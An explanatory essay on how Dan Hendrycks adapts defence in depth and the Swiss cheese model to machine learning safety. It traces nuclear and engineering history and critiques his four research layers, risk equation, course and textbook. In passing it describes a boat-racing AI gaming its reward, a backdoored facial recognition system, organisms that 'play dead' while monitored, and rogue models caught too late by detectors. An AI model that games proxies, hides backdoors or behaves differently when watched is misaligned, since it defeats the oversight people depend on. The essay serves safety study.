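# Dan Hendrycks on defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model in machine learning safety

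## What did Hendrycks take from safety engineering, and why?

Defence in depth means protecting people or equipment with several safeguards, so that if one fails, the others still prevent or limit the harm. The idea began in military planning and later became a basic principle of nuclear safety. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies it to artificial intelligence. He thinks every safeguard for AI has weaknesses, so researchers should develop several and use them together.

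The idea appears in four works. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorted technical safety research into four areas and drew them as layers of protection. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) added the vocabulary of risk analysis ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). Hendrycks's course, Intro to ML Safety, also dates from 2022. The last work is a textbook, which became free to read online with the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). The print edition is dated 2025.

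Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed from safety engineering because they thought that writing on AI safety lacked a grounded discussion of risk, while dozens of other industries had time-tested concepts. In his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks adds that most people think about AI risk through conceptual models they have never spelled out, and he wants to replace these with explicit ones.

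Two terms from that vocabulary recur throughout his work. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and a failure mode is a particular way a system can fail. If a valve leaks a flammable substance, the leak is the failure mode and the substance is the hazard. A hazard does not always put people at risk. A shark, for example, harms nobody if everyone stays out of the water. Hendrycks gives the pursuit of wrong goals as a possible failure mode for AI, and a rapidly changing environment as a possible hazard, because a system may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of its training.

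His everyday example of layered protection is avoiding a virus by wearing a mask, keeping a distance from others and washing one's hands. Any of these precautions can fail, for instance if the mask fits badly or a shop is crowded, but someone who takes all three is less likely to fall ill than someone who relies on one.

### From trenches to reactors

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock traces the term "defence in depth" to the First World War. French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who broke the front line would not break through completely. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, written for the NRC by Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), dates the strategy much earlier. Both accounts agree that the principle is to slow an attacker across several lines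 instead of relying on one strong line.

The people who ran the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War adopted the military language. They feared an explosive release of radiation and set up "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. If the main shutdown system and its backup both failed, a third system would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The earliest use of the phrase "defense in depth" that the NRC's historian found is from 1958, in reference to plutonium extraction at Hanford. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, used it in a 1965 letter to Congress about civilian reactors, and it remained in use.

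Drouin and colleagues explain the engineering logic using the example of a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into perfecting that one engine. Using different types of engine lowers the risk further.

Nuclear engineers found that a row of physical barriers was not enough, because the barriers themselves needed protection. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, gives the fullest account of their response, which has five levels. First, conservative design and good construction keep the plant from operating abnormally. Second, control systems and surveillance catch any abnormal operation that still occurs. Third, engineered safety features deal with the accidents that the designers planned for.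 Fourth, accident management deals with worse ones. Fifth, emergency response outside the plant limits the effects of radioactive material that has escaped.

The advisory group put prevention first because a plant near its normal state behaves more predictably than one already in trouble, so measures that keep it there tend to work better than measures that limit damage. The group also wanted the levels to be independent of one another, and held that operators must not run a plant with one layer missing just because it had others. The scheme is still in use, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

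Hendrycks took the principle from this history more than the five levels. In the nuclear scheme, each level takes effect when the one before it has failed. His four layers are areas of research, which don't follow one another in time.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The Swiss cheese model Hendrycks uses comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) shows that Reason developed it in several steps over about ten years, directly influenced by John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Reason presented the model to doctors in *Human error* (2000), an article in the *BMJ*.

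Reason assumed that people will make errors even in the best organisations, and asked why the defences failed to contain them. The defences can be devices such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, or procedures. He was arguing against what he called the person approach, which explains accidents by the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of the people closest to them. Its usual remedies are blame, retraining and another written procedure.

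Reason wrote that each defence would ideally be intact but in practice resembles a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard reach its victims.

He gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and procedural violations. Their effect on the defences is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and they may lie dormant for years. They can make errors more likely, through understaffing or time pressure, or leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

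The operators at Chernobyl committed active failures when they broke procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Followers of the person approach would often look no further for causes. Reason held that nearly all such acts have earlier causes in the organisation. He argued that people can find and repair these latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

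The model spread fast. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who in 2000 recalled a conference at which six speakers in a row showed Swiss cheese diagrams.

Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the slices and called the result a "highly simplified model". The text accompanying their diagram does not explicitly include Reason's distinction between the two causes of holes. The idea reappears a year later, when Hendrycks and Mazeika describe something close to a latent condition. They define a systemic hazard as one that arises from the wider social and technical setting, including safety culture and management.

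### The case for starting early

Layers take time to build, and Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 that work on them should not wait for more powerful systems. They cited a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, which estimated that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development. Attention to safety achieves less later on, because unsafe choices are by then deeply embedded. Hendrycks and Mazeika repeat the figure and add that late safety features cost more and are sometimes infeasible, so developers deploy systems without them.

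NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) says that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions fall in the concept, requirements and architecture stages. Frola and Miller's 75 percent measures something similar, so it is ordinary for aerospace. But they were writing about the acquisition of aircraft, which stay in service for decades and are expensive to alter. An AI developer who trains new models every few months can revisit early choices more often, so the figure is better treated as a rule of thumb from another industry than as a measurement of AI development.

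The internet is a closer comparison, since it is software and its users could in principle have updated it. Its designers built it as an academic tool, without safety or security in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues note that after decades of patches, its security measures are still incomplete and increasingly complex. An early design choice can persist even when it looks easy to change, because so much else comes to depend on it.

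They also think that safety methods need time for researchers to find their flaws. Their example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, the statement that four colours are enough for any map. It passed peer review, and nobody found the flaw for years. If experts can miss an error in a published proof for that long, a safety technique finished just before deployment has had too little scrutiny.

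Hendrycks and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how competition can compromise safety. Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices to keep up with its rivals. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that market incentives alone will not produce safe AI, and that regulation usually arrives only after a catastrophe. They argue that early research would help by making safe systems cheaper to build, which would reduce the pressure to compromise on safety, and by giving regulators ready-made solutions to require.

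The example supports the first half of that claim better than the second. Boeing took shortcuts when it designed the 737 MAX, even though aviation had one of the most mature safety traditions of any industry. Ready-made methods make safety easier to achieve, but someone still has to insist on using them.

### Principles instead of protocols

Hendrycks and colleagues warn AI developers against simply copying other industries' safety procedures. Unlike ordinary software, whose instructions programmers write, a learned system gets its behaviour from numerical weights that a training process adjusts and that people cannot readily interpret. Testing it on particular cases tells developers little about how completely it covers all the others. A short patch will not make it free of errors, and their causes are hard to locate because the system has no clean division into modules. Larger models also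 acquire abilities that nobody planned, and future ones may act more like agents, with open-ended tasks in complicated surroundings.

Safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, and the 2021 paper predicts that software methods will likewise fall short for machine learning.

Hendrycks also writes on page 178 of the textbook that technologies such as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons each have their own uses and risks, so applying the safety protocols of one technology to another may mislead, or leave gaps where the two differ. He then calls AI safety "a special case of safety engineering". The two statements are compatible if general principles carry over (define the hazards, avoid reliance on a single safeguard, expect failures) and each field works out its own measures.

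An AI developer can copy the layers of defence used in nuclear plants without having the evidence that made engineers trust those layers. According to the IAEA group, nuclear designers listed possible accidents and estimated their frequency from general industrial experience. They could then demonstrate that the safety systems coped with each one. No comparable list exists for an AI model whose users discover new abilities after its release.

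### Reducing risk instead of solving alignment

AI safety researchers often speak of "solving the alignment problem", which Hendrycks considers the wrong goal. He takes the phrase to mean aligning AI perfectly with human values, which could in theory reduce to zero the probability that an AI makes a catastrophic decision.

His argument starts from the premise that real-world risk is never zero. The textbook gives little support for this, but Hendrycks and Mazeika give four reasons: adversaries, the long tail of rare events, emergent behaviour, and unknown unknowns. All four produce failures that designers cannot list in advance, so nobody can show that they have removed every failure mode.

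Even if a system's objectives were perfectly aligned, other dangers would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an extreme event could cause the system to apply its training wrongly, and that an attacker could compromise the software it runs on. They draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which were reliable but became very dangerous during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil. In his 2023 talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks said that the problem touches so many parts of society that he is suspicious of any claim to solve it. He told a questioner afterwards that, in his personal view, competitive pressures matter most for how safe things turn out.

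Hendrycks's last premise is that talk of a solution implies that an airtight one exists, and researchers who search for it may neglect practical measures that would reduce the risk considerably. He concludes that they should pursue several lines of research at once and aim to make catastrophic risk negligible. As an example of negligible risk, he gives a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. Although this target isn't zero, it is still demanding, at about one in a million per year if the risk is spread evenly.

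Hendrycks makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that zero risk is unattainable, which is well supported, at least for a technology that people will attack and use in unforeseen conditions. The second is that aiming for zero risk misdirects effort. This does not follow from the first, since people can make good progress towards an ideal they will never reach. It is a claim about how researchers behave, and Hendrycks gives no example of a group that passed over useful safeguards while looking for a perfect one. He says only that a narrow focus on eliminating risk "could be counterproductive".

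As a comparison, Hendrycks writes that people who build AI talk of improving capabilities and never of "solving the intelligence problem". But Google DeepMind's founders long described their mission as solving intelligence, and the company seems to have done incremental work anyway. The meaning of "solving" also matters, because a researcher may use it for getting a powerful system to reliably try to do what people want, without promising that nothing will ever go wrong.

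Hendrycks's works differ on where risk reduction should stop. He and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that ordinary risks become acceptable past some level of reliability, but that existential risks do not, because a single failure is permanent, so developers must keep improving. The textbook's 0.01% looks more like a level at which developers could stop, though it would be hard to reach.

Alignment is still an important part of this approach. In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks described it as making the model itself less hazardous, so that it remains safe if some of the techniques for controlling it fail. He counted it among preventive measures and agreed that these can be more effective than protective ones, which limit the damage afterwards, but added, "I still think you want all of them." The nuclear advisory group had also ranked preventive measures above protective ones in 1996.

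## What are the four layers in his diagram, and what does each do?

Near the end of the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues draw their four research areas (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) as slices of Swiss cheese. They caption the drawing "A Swiss cheese model of ML Safety research" and explain that work in several areas creates several layers of protection. Each slice therefore stands for a field of research, whereas in Reason's original model it stood for a defence already in place, such as an alarm.

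The paper is a research agenda for academics, and its account of what AI systems can do dates from 2021. Parts of it extend *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. Systemic safety is one of the additions. In a later co-written post, Hendrycks explains that many academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, which may be why so many of the paper's examples are everyday ones.

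### Robustness

People who work on robustness try to build AI systems that keep working in extreme or unusual situations and under deliberate attack.

A driverless car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and disregard one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each of these cases is rare, but there are so many that cars will meet some of them, and a single mistake can kill. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that petabytes of driving data had not solved the problem. They suggested testing systems on simulated shocks, including ones that people find hard. They thought matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people cope with large, rare events.

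Attacks need a different kind of test. Most researchers at the time studied attackers who could only alter an image in ways a person would hardly notice. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this too narrow, and wanted defences that would also work against obvious alterations and against kinds of attack that nobody had specified in advance. Malware, for example, can get past a detector without looking almost identical to harmless software.

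### Monitoring

Monitoring covers the tools that help people notice hazards, inspect models and decide when to overrule them. An anomaly detector, for example, flags unusual inputs or behaviour so that a person can intervene or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. It has to catch most anomalies while raising few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms start to ignore them.

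Operators also need to know how far to trust a model's answers. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues also include honesty, which means that a model asserts only what it believes. In 2021, language models often gave fluent explanations of their answers that were entirely made up.

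The hardest part of monitoring is finding functions that a model does not normally display. In the paper's example, an adversary has tampered with the training of a facial recognition system that controls the entrance to a building, so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The system behaves correctly with everyone else, so ordinary tests do not reveal the tampering. Researchers call this a backdoor or trojan. Hidden abilities can also arise without an adversary. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic although nobody had explicitly trained them to.

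Researchers can test a detection method by planting a hidden function and seeing whether the method finds it. Hendrycks said in his 2023 talk that people who cannot find trojans planted by other humans have little hope of finding those of a very smart AI. Success with planted trojans is weaker evidence than failure, because a function that arose by itself might look quite different. The 2021 paper also mentions digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a monitor checked them and then resumed their usual behaviour.

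### Alignment

In this scheme, alignment concerns the dangers that come from a model's own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the technical work into four problems. Goals such as human wellbeing are hard to specify, and they are hard to pursue even once specified. Developers therefore train systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, but a proxy tends to become a poor stand-in when a system optimises it hard. Finally, a system can cause side effects that neither it nor its developers intended.

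The developers of a boat racing game rewarded an AI player for its score as a proxy for winning the race. The player instead learned to score highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats. The paper's proposals for avoiding such results range from better models of human values to systems that favour easily reversible actions.

There is also a social problem, because companies will choose the goals of many powerful systems and do not pursue only the public interest. Even a perfect technique for giving a machine its owner's goals would not solve it.

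### Systemic safety

An AI system can also fail because of its surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues chose two examples, insecure software and poor decisions by institutions, and proposed using machine learning to improve both. They stressed that the list was incomplete and that policy work would matter too. They kept to technical projects because they expected most readers to be technical researchers.

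The cybersecurity example starts with the ordinary software around every model. An attacker who breaks into that software could take control of an autonomous system without deceiving the model. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Hendrycks adds that attackers may have strong incentives to steal models. Defenders could train AI to detect intruders and repair insecure code.

For institutions, the paper proposes forecasting systems that would help political leaders and military commanders in a crisis. Researchers could test a system by giving it only the information available before a historical event and asking it to predict what happened. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders might rely on such a tool too much, or take greater risks because they had it.

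They also forecast that AI could sharply reduce the skill needed for hacking and give attackers an advantage, though they called the severity of this risk speculative. In the textbook, Hendrycks cites early evidence of AI hacking abilities, and by 2026 AI models could find and exploit flaws in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws first, so it is less clear that attackers will gain more.

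### Why alignment is not enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their conclusion that safety requires all four areas. A system with the wrong goals may be dangerous even if nobody attacks it. A system with the right goals could still face extreme events or an attacker's deceptive inputs, which robustness deals with, and break-ins, which systemic safety deals with. Monitoring is needed because someone could use the system for harmful purposes, or it could develop abilities that nobody knew about.

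This is a good argument against working on alignment alone. Each of these routes to harm stays open even if the system's goals were right to begin with, and none of them is far-fetched. But the argument doesn't establish how much effort each area deserves, and it is compatible with putting nearly all of the effort into one. It also doesn't establish that four is the right number. Hendrycks and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, and a fifth area would fit just as easily.

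### The risk equation

The 2021 paper does not explain why these areas belong together, beyond the fact that each covers something the others miss. Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied a reason in 2022 with an equation from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from towns, and reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

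The equation shows which way each factor moves the risk, but not exactly how much. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so halving all three factors would not necessarily cut the risk to an eighth.

They then match the areas to the factors. Alignment makes hazards from the model itself rarer and less severe. Monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

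In the textbook, Hendrycks splits the hazard into probability and severity and adds up the results for every hazardous event. He explains the terms using a slippery floor. A fall is more probable the more slippery the floor is, and more severe on marble than on carpet. Exposure depends on how many people cross the floor, and vulnerability on things like their age and bone density. The result can also be divided by the ability to cope, which is higher here for people with access to good medical care.

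The areas match the factors only loosely. In the floor example, the vulnerable party is the person who might break a bone, but for robustness it is the AI. If an attacker fools a driverless car, the car's lack of robustness makes a crash more likely, but how badly a pedestrian suffers depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's health. By the textbook's definitions, robustness here seems to affect probability as much as vulnerability.

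Monitoring reduces exposure only if somebody acts on the warning in time. In the post he co-wrote, Hendrycks lists this among the criticisms of anomaly detection. A detector is useless if it reveals a rogue model too late for anyone to stop it, and catching an AI lying does not motivate it to be honest. He and his co-author do not endorse every criticism they list. In their own case for anomaly detection, they write that any serious attempt at safety needs a way to detect failures of prevention, and that early detection is crucial.

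The equation divides by the ability to cope, which Hendrycks and Mazeika say may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI, making the risk infinite. Making the disaster ten times less likely would then still leave the risk infinite, yet their paper says that each such reduction is very valuable. The equation is therefore more useful for thinking of safety measures than for comparing the worst catastrophes.

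### Working through proxy gaming

Hendrycks shows how to use the equation with the kind of failure that occurred in the boat race. Proxy gaming happens when an AI over-optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, at the expense of what they actually want. In the textbook, Hendrycks goes through the factors and asks what would lower each one:

- **Exposure:** developers can monitor the AI for unusual behaviour and catch the gaming at an early stage.
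- **Hazard:** they can try to make the AI want the real goal, and limit its power so that it does less damage if it pursues the proxy instead.
- **Vulnerability:** they can make the proxy more accurate, make AI systems harder to exploit, or depend on AI less.

Several of these measures still help when another fails. If the AI never learns the real goal, limits on its power reduce the damage, and a detector may reveal what it is doing. The last measure needs no technical progress, since an organisation can decide not to hand over an important task.

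Researchers can also measure proxy gaming in the laboratory. In his talk, Hendrycks described an experiment from a paper co-written by John Schulman, who was also one of his own co-authors in 2021. The experimenters start with a trained judge, treated as the gold standard, and use its judgments to train a second, less accurate judge, the proxy. An AI then learns to score highly with the proxy while both judges score it. At first both scores rise. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold standard's does not, the AI has begun to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

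This experiment also clarifies which area proxy gaming belongs to. An AI that games its proxy has the wrong goal, which is a matter of alignment. But the proxy is often a neural network too, and the AI acts like an attacker searching it for weaknesses, which is a matter of robustness. The 2021 paper covers proxy gaming under alignment, although Hendrycks and colleagues say there that robustness and monitoring are key to reducing it. The textbook covers it under robustness.

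### Changing names and boundaries

Hendrycks and colleagues revised the 2021 paper four times, most recently in June 2022. The fourth area was "External Safety" in the third version, from December 2021, and later became "Systemic Safety", which better matches the systemic hazards that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe.

The abstract on the paper's web page also now describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" instead of "steering ML systems", though the latest PDF keeps the original wording. The new phrase makes alignment easier to place in the risk equation because it refers to a source of danger rather than only to something people do.

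In the textbook's discussion of risk, Hendrycks uses "control" where the paper uses "alignment". He still uses "alignment" as the heading of a long part of the previous chapter, where he explains that he is concentrating on how to control AI systems and leaving which values they should have to a later chapter. Control is therefore only part of alignment, although a reader who goes straight to the equation could easily think the two words mean the same thing.

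Topics besides proxy gaming have also moved between layers. Honesty was part of monitoring in 2021 because honest answers help people oversee a model. By 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed dishonesty among the hazards that alignment should reduce. Methods for making a model forget dangerous abilities also began under monitoring and are under alignment in the textbook.

Systemic safety has changed the most. In 2021 the main concern was that insecure or turbulent surroundings could cause AI systems to fail or fall into the wrong hands. The textbook puts more weight on using AI to protect society from dangers that AI may worsen, including pandemics and misinformation as well as cyberattacks. Hendrycks adds that physical measures, such as better ventilation in buildings, could be even more valuable than digital ones.

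These changes barely weaken the argument for several layers, which depends only on different kinds of work addressing different dangers. But they do mean that the exact borders between the layers aren't very significant. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest another way to divide much of the field, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics.

### Research areas and working barriers

Reason's slices are defences that a hazard must get through one after another. The slices in this drawing suggest the same sequence, but they are fields of research, and a hazard meets only the safeguards a developer has installed, some of which may have come out of that research. A hole in the robustness slice could therefore mean that no one knows how to stop a certain attack, or that researchers found a defence years ago and the developer decided not to pay for it. More research would help in the first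 case but might do nothing in the second.

The Swiss cheese drawing in the textbook is closer to Reason's. Its slices include safety culture and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Hendrycks also gives an example of layers that do follow one another in time. To guard against unexpected abilities, a developer can increase the computing power used for training in small steps, so that fewer new abilities appear at once. The developer then screens the model for dangerous abilities, releases it to a few users before everyone else, and keeps watching for anomalies after release. An ability that the screening misses may still be discovered while only a few people have access.

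Systemic safety fits the row of slices least well. Hendrycks (2021) left it out of *Unsolved ML safety problems*, which previewed the paper by describing the other three areas. He set it apart again in his 2023 talk and in the textbook, where he explains that the other three reduce risk through the AI's design, while systemic safety deals with the environment the AI operates in.

That environment can determine whether the other layers are there at all. Someone who steals a model can run it on their own computers, where the developer's anomaly detectors don't monitor it. Poor cybersecurity can therefore leave a hole in one slice and also remove the monitoring slice.

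## How do the course and the textbook teach layered safety?

Hendrycks spent eight months preparing Intro to ML Safety before the Center for AI Safety announced it in 2022. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the course is for people who already know machine learning, from working researchers to undergraduates who want to start in safety research. Its makers did not want to rely on readers being unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, as they thought most other introductions did. They left out topics that nobody could yet study with machine learning experiments.

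The course is organised mostly around the four areas of the diagram. It opens with background and hazard analysis, continues with a part on each area, and ends with existential risk. The later timetable, *Schedule*, lists 23 lectures, 13 of them on the four areas, including five on monitoring and two on robustness. Students also write code, for example to detect anomalies and trojans. An eight-week online version, advertised in *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, kept the same four areas.

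### Three lectures on safety engineering

The course's makers began with general lessons that have held across many industries, including some, such as information security, that also face intelligent adversaries.

The lecture on risk decomposition teaches the risk equation and matches its factors to areas of research. In the textbook, Hendrycks adds that people who assess an AI system need to know what it tends to do as well as what it can do. An AI might be able to seize critical infrastructure, but the risk also depends on how likely it is to try.

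The lecture on accident models compares theories of how accidents happen, including the Swiss cheese model and several others that appear in the textbook.

The third lecture is about black swans. Europeans believed that all swans were white until Dutch explorers found black ones in Australia in 1697. In risk analysis, a tail event is a rare event with a very large effect, and a black swan is a tail event that nobody anticipated. Tail events occur in distributions with a long tail, such as musicians' income, where the top 1% of artists earn about 77% of the revenue. Human height does not have a long tail, since nobody is 100 metres tall.

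A single tail event can dominate the average. In one of the textbook's charts, most events have an impact between 0 and 10. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the mean from about 4 to about 14, while the median stays near 3. An AI developer therefore can't conclude that the risk is small just because its system has caused only small accidents so far. People can't know the details of an emergency in advance, so Hendrycks advises them to "plan to plan" by deciding beforehand who will meet and how they will coordinate.

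### An engineer's review

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by an oil and gas engineer who had worked with safety engineering but not with machine learning. It praises the course's practical approach and the use of several imperfect barriers to reach a reasonably low level of risk. Its main complaint is that many topics seemed poorly connected to their part of the course, or to safety at all. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, added replies to the text.

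The reviewer thought systemic safety improves everything else without being a barrier itself. Woodside answered that parts of it are barriers, such as stopping attackers from stealing a model. The reviewer also doubted that rotating pictures to improve an image classifier would help align a far more powerful AI. Woodside agreed, but said such work can show what more general robustness requires.

His answers explain why particular topics are in the course, but the reviewer also wanted a clear statement of the problem they all address. The diagram doesn't provide one, because it only places each topic in one of four fields, and students still have to work out which hazard the topic defends against. A commenter on the review pointed out that the course's makers had explained many of these connections in a separate series of posts. The commenter suspected that they had kept the explanations separate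 on purpose, because some students want only the technical material and might be put off by talk of existential risk.

### Eight design principles

Hendrycks wrote the textbook for a wider audience, including readers who have never studied AI. Its fourth chapter gives eight principles for designing safe systems and suggests how to apply them to AI.

| Principle | Meaning | Application to AI |
|---|---|---|
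| Redundancy | Backup parts can do the same critical job, as a handbrake can stop a car if the foot brake fails | A "moral parliament", in which representatives of several moral theories negotiate and vote on what the AI should do |
| Separation of duties | Nobody controls the whole system alone | Several specialised AI models instead of one general model |
| Least privilege | Each agent has only the access it needs | No internet connection or high-level access to confidential data without good reason |
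| Fail-safes | The system stays safe when it fails, like a lift whose brakes clamp shut if the cables break | An AI that stops acting when its confidence drops too low, or a kill switch |
| Antifragility | The system becomes stronger after setbacks | An AI that keeps learning after its release |
| Negative feedback | A change triggers a response that counteracts it, as sweating cools the body | Watchdogs that notice when an AI is gaining power and trigger its disconnection |
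| Transparency | Operators understand the system well enough to use it safely | Research into how a model reaches its decisions |
| Defence in depth | Several safeguards work together because each has weaknesses | Safety training, an artificial conscience and watchdogs in the same system |

Hendrycks warns that some of the principles can be useless or harmful in certain systems. Antifragility is his clearest case. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

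Hendrycks first defines defence in depth as using several design principles instead of relying on one. Unlike the other seven principles, it is therefore more a rule for combining safeguards than a safeguard in itself.

An exercise in *Safe Design Principles*, on the textbook's website, asks students to name the principle behind each of several precautions. In one example, somebody going on a boat trip checks that the boat is in good condition, learns to swim and wears a lifejacket. The answer is defence in depth, because a sound boat makes an accident less likely and the other two precautions help if the person ends up in the water. Another example is a suspension bridge whose cables contain so many wires that a few can break without harm. The answer there is redundancy, because all the wires do the same job.

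### Counting nines

The textbook measures reliability in nines. If p is the probability that a system works as intended, its number of nines, k, is:

k = −log10(1 − p)

The probability of failure is 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a driverless car that gets 99% of its decisions right. The base-10 logarithm of 0.01 is −2, so the car has two nines. At 99.9%, the probability of failure is 0.001 and the car has three nines.

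Improving from 99% to 99.9% cuts the car's mistakes from one in 100 decisions to about one in 1,000, on average, while the much larger percentage-point gain from 50% to 75% only halves them. If mistakes are independent, a car with three nines still has about a 63% chance of making at least one in its next 1,000 decisions.

The formula for nines includes the probability of failure but not its severity, so nines don't measure risk. An AI that plays games and an AI that drives a car may both have three nines, but a mistake by the AI driving the car can kill someone.

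Hendrycks also uses nines to estimate how much an extra layer reduces risk. He thinks it is often reasonable to assume that a new layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk, which adds one nine. His example has three layers. Further training makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests. An artificial conscience usually keeps the model from sacrificing human wellbeing to its objective, but fails 10% of the time. AI watchdogs catch 90% of misbehaviour. Together, the three layers would let through one danger in 1,000.

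That result requires every layer to deal with the same danger and to catch 90% of what the others miss, but the layers in the example don't all deal with the same danger. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it from causing harm nobody asked for while pursuing its own objective. Only the conscience and the watchdogs guard against that harm, so the system has at most two nines of protection from it. The 90% is also an assumption, and Hendrycks gives no measurements to support it.

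### Before and after an accident

Hendrycks uses the Titanic to show why a system needs protective layers as well as preventive ones. Many people thought the ship was unsinkable because it had watertight compartments, but it did not have enough lifeboats for everyone on board.

The textbook's Swiss cheese figure puts both kinds of layer in one row. Hendrycks concludes from it that people can add slices or shrink the holes in the ones they have. In his virus example, that means taking another precaution or getting a mask that fits better.

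The bow tie model puts the accident at the knot in the middle, preventive measures on the left and protective measures on the right. For a rock climber, the accident is a fall, chalk on the hands is a preventive measure, and a cushioned floor is a protective one. When Hendrycks applies the model to proxy gaming, he puts limits on the AI's power on the left and, on the right, detectors that reveal the gaming early enough for people to correct it.

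The engineer who reviewed the course objected to a similar bow tie diagram there. The reviewer counted monitoring as prevention, because an alarm that detects a wet floor doesn't make a fall any less painful. Woodside mentioned in reply that a detector could also stop people from using an AI in dangerous situations, which is prevention too. But whether a detector counts as prevention depends on which event is in the middle of the diagram. It does if the event is the damage itself, but if the event is the moment when an AI starts to game its proxy, the detector works afterwards and limits the damage. The reviewer also noted that when the event is an existential catastrophe, nothing useful can go on the right, because nobody can recover from it.

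### Why the Swiss cheese model can mislead

Hendrycks criticises the models he has just taught. He groups the Swiss cheese and bow tie models with fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a possible accident to its causes. All three are component failure models, which trace accidents to failed parts or a chain of events. He writes that safety engineers largely consider them "overly simplistic and outdated", and that they don't suit many of today's complex systems.

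An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had thrusters to slow its descent and leg sensors to detect landing, so that the software could switch the thrusters off. In 1999, as the craft approached Mars, its legs unfolded and the sensors registered this as a landing. The software switched off the thrusters too early, and the craft crashed.

Another problem is that causes can form loops. Suppose an AI ranks advertisements by how often people click on them. An advertisement at the top of the page gets more clicks just because of its position. If the AI makes too little allowance for this, it may keep a poor advertisement there because of those clicks. The ranking and the clicks affect each other, so the problem didn't start with either one.

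People who look for a single root cause may also miss conditions that make many accidents more likely. If guests at a crowded party keep spilling their drinks, the host could ask the clumsiest ones to be careful, but a larger room would probably help more. Safety engineers call the place where the spill happens the "sharp end" and the conditions behind it the "blunt end". Hendrycks thinks that changes at the blunt end are often more effective. He suggests, for example, that using fewer autonomous weapons might reduce the risk from a rogue AI more than adding safeguards against losing control of it.

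This last criticism is unfair to Reason, because his model includes latent conditions, which are at the blunt end. The textbook leaves them out of its short account of the model, then presents a similar idea as a correction to the model.

The lander is a better objection. Its designers would have had to notice the interaction in advance, and checking each part for faults would not have revealed it. A defender of the model could say that the software had a hole, because it should have ignored the signal until the craft was near the ground, but people can describe almost any accident that way afterwards.

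### Safety as control

The textbook's alternatives are systemic accident models, which explain accidents through interactions, feedback and organisational conditions across the whole system. The most pessimistic is the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. It predicts that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Added safeguards may not help, since they can make the system more complex.

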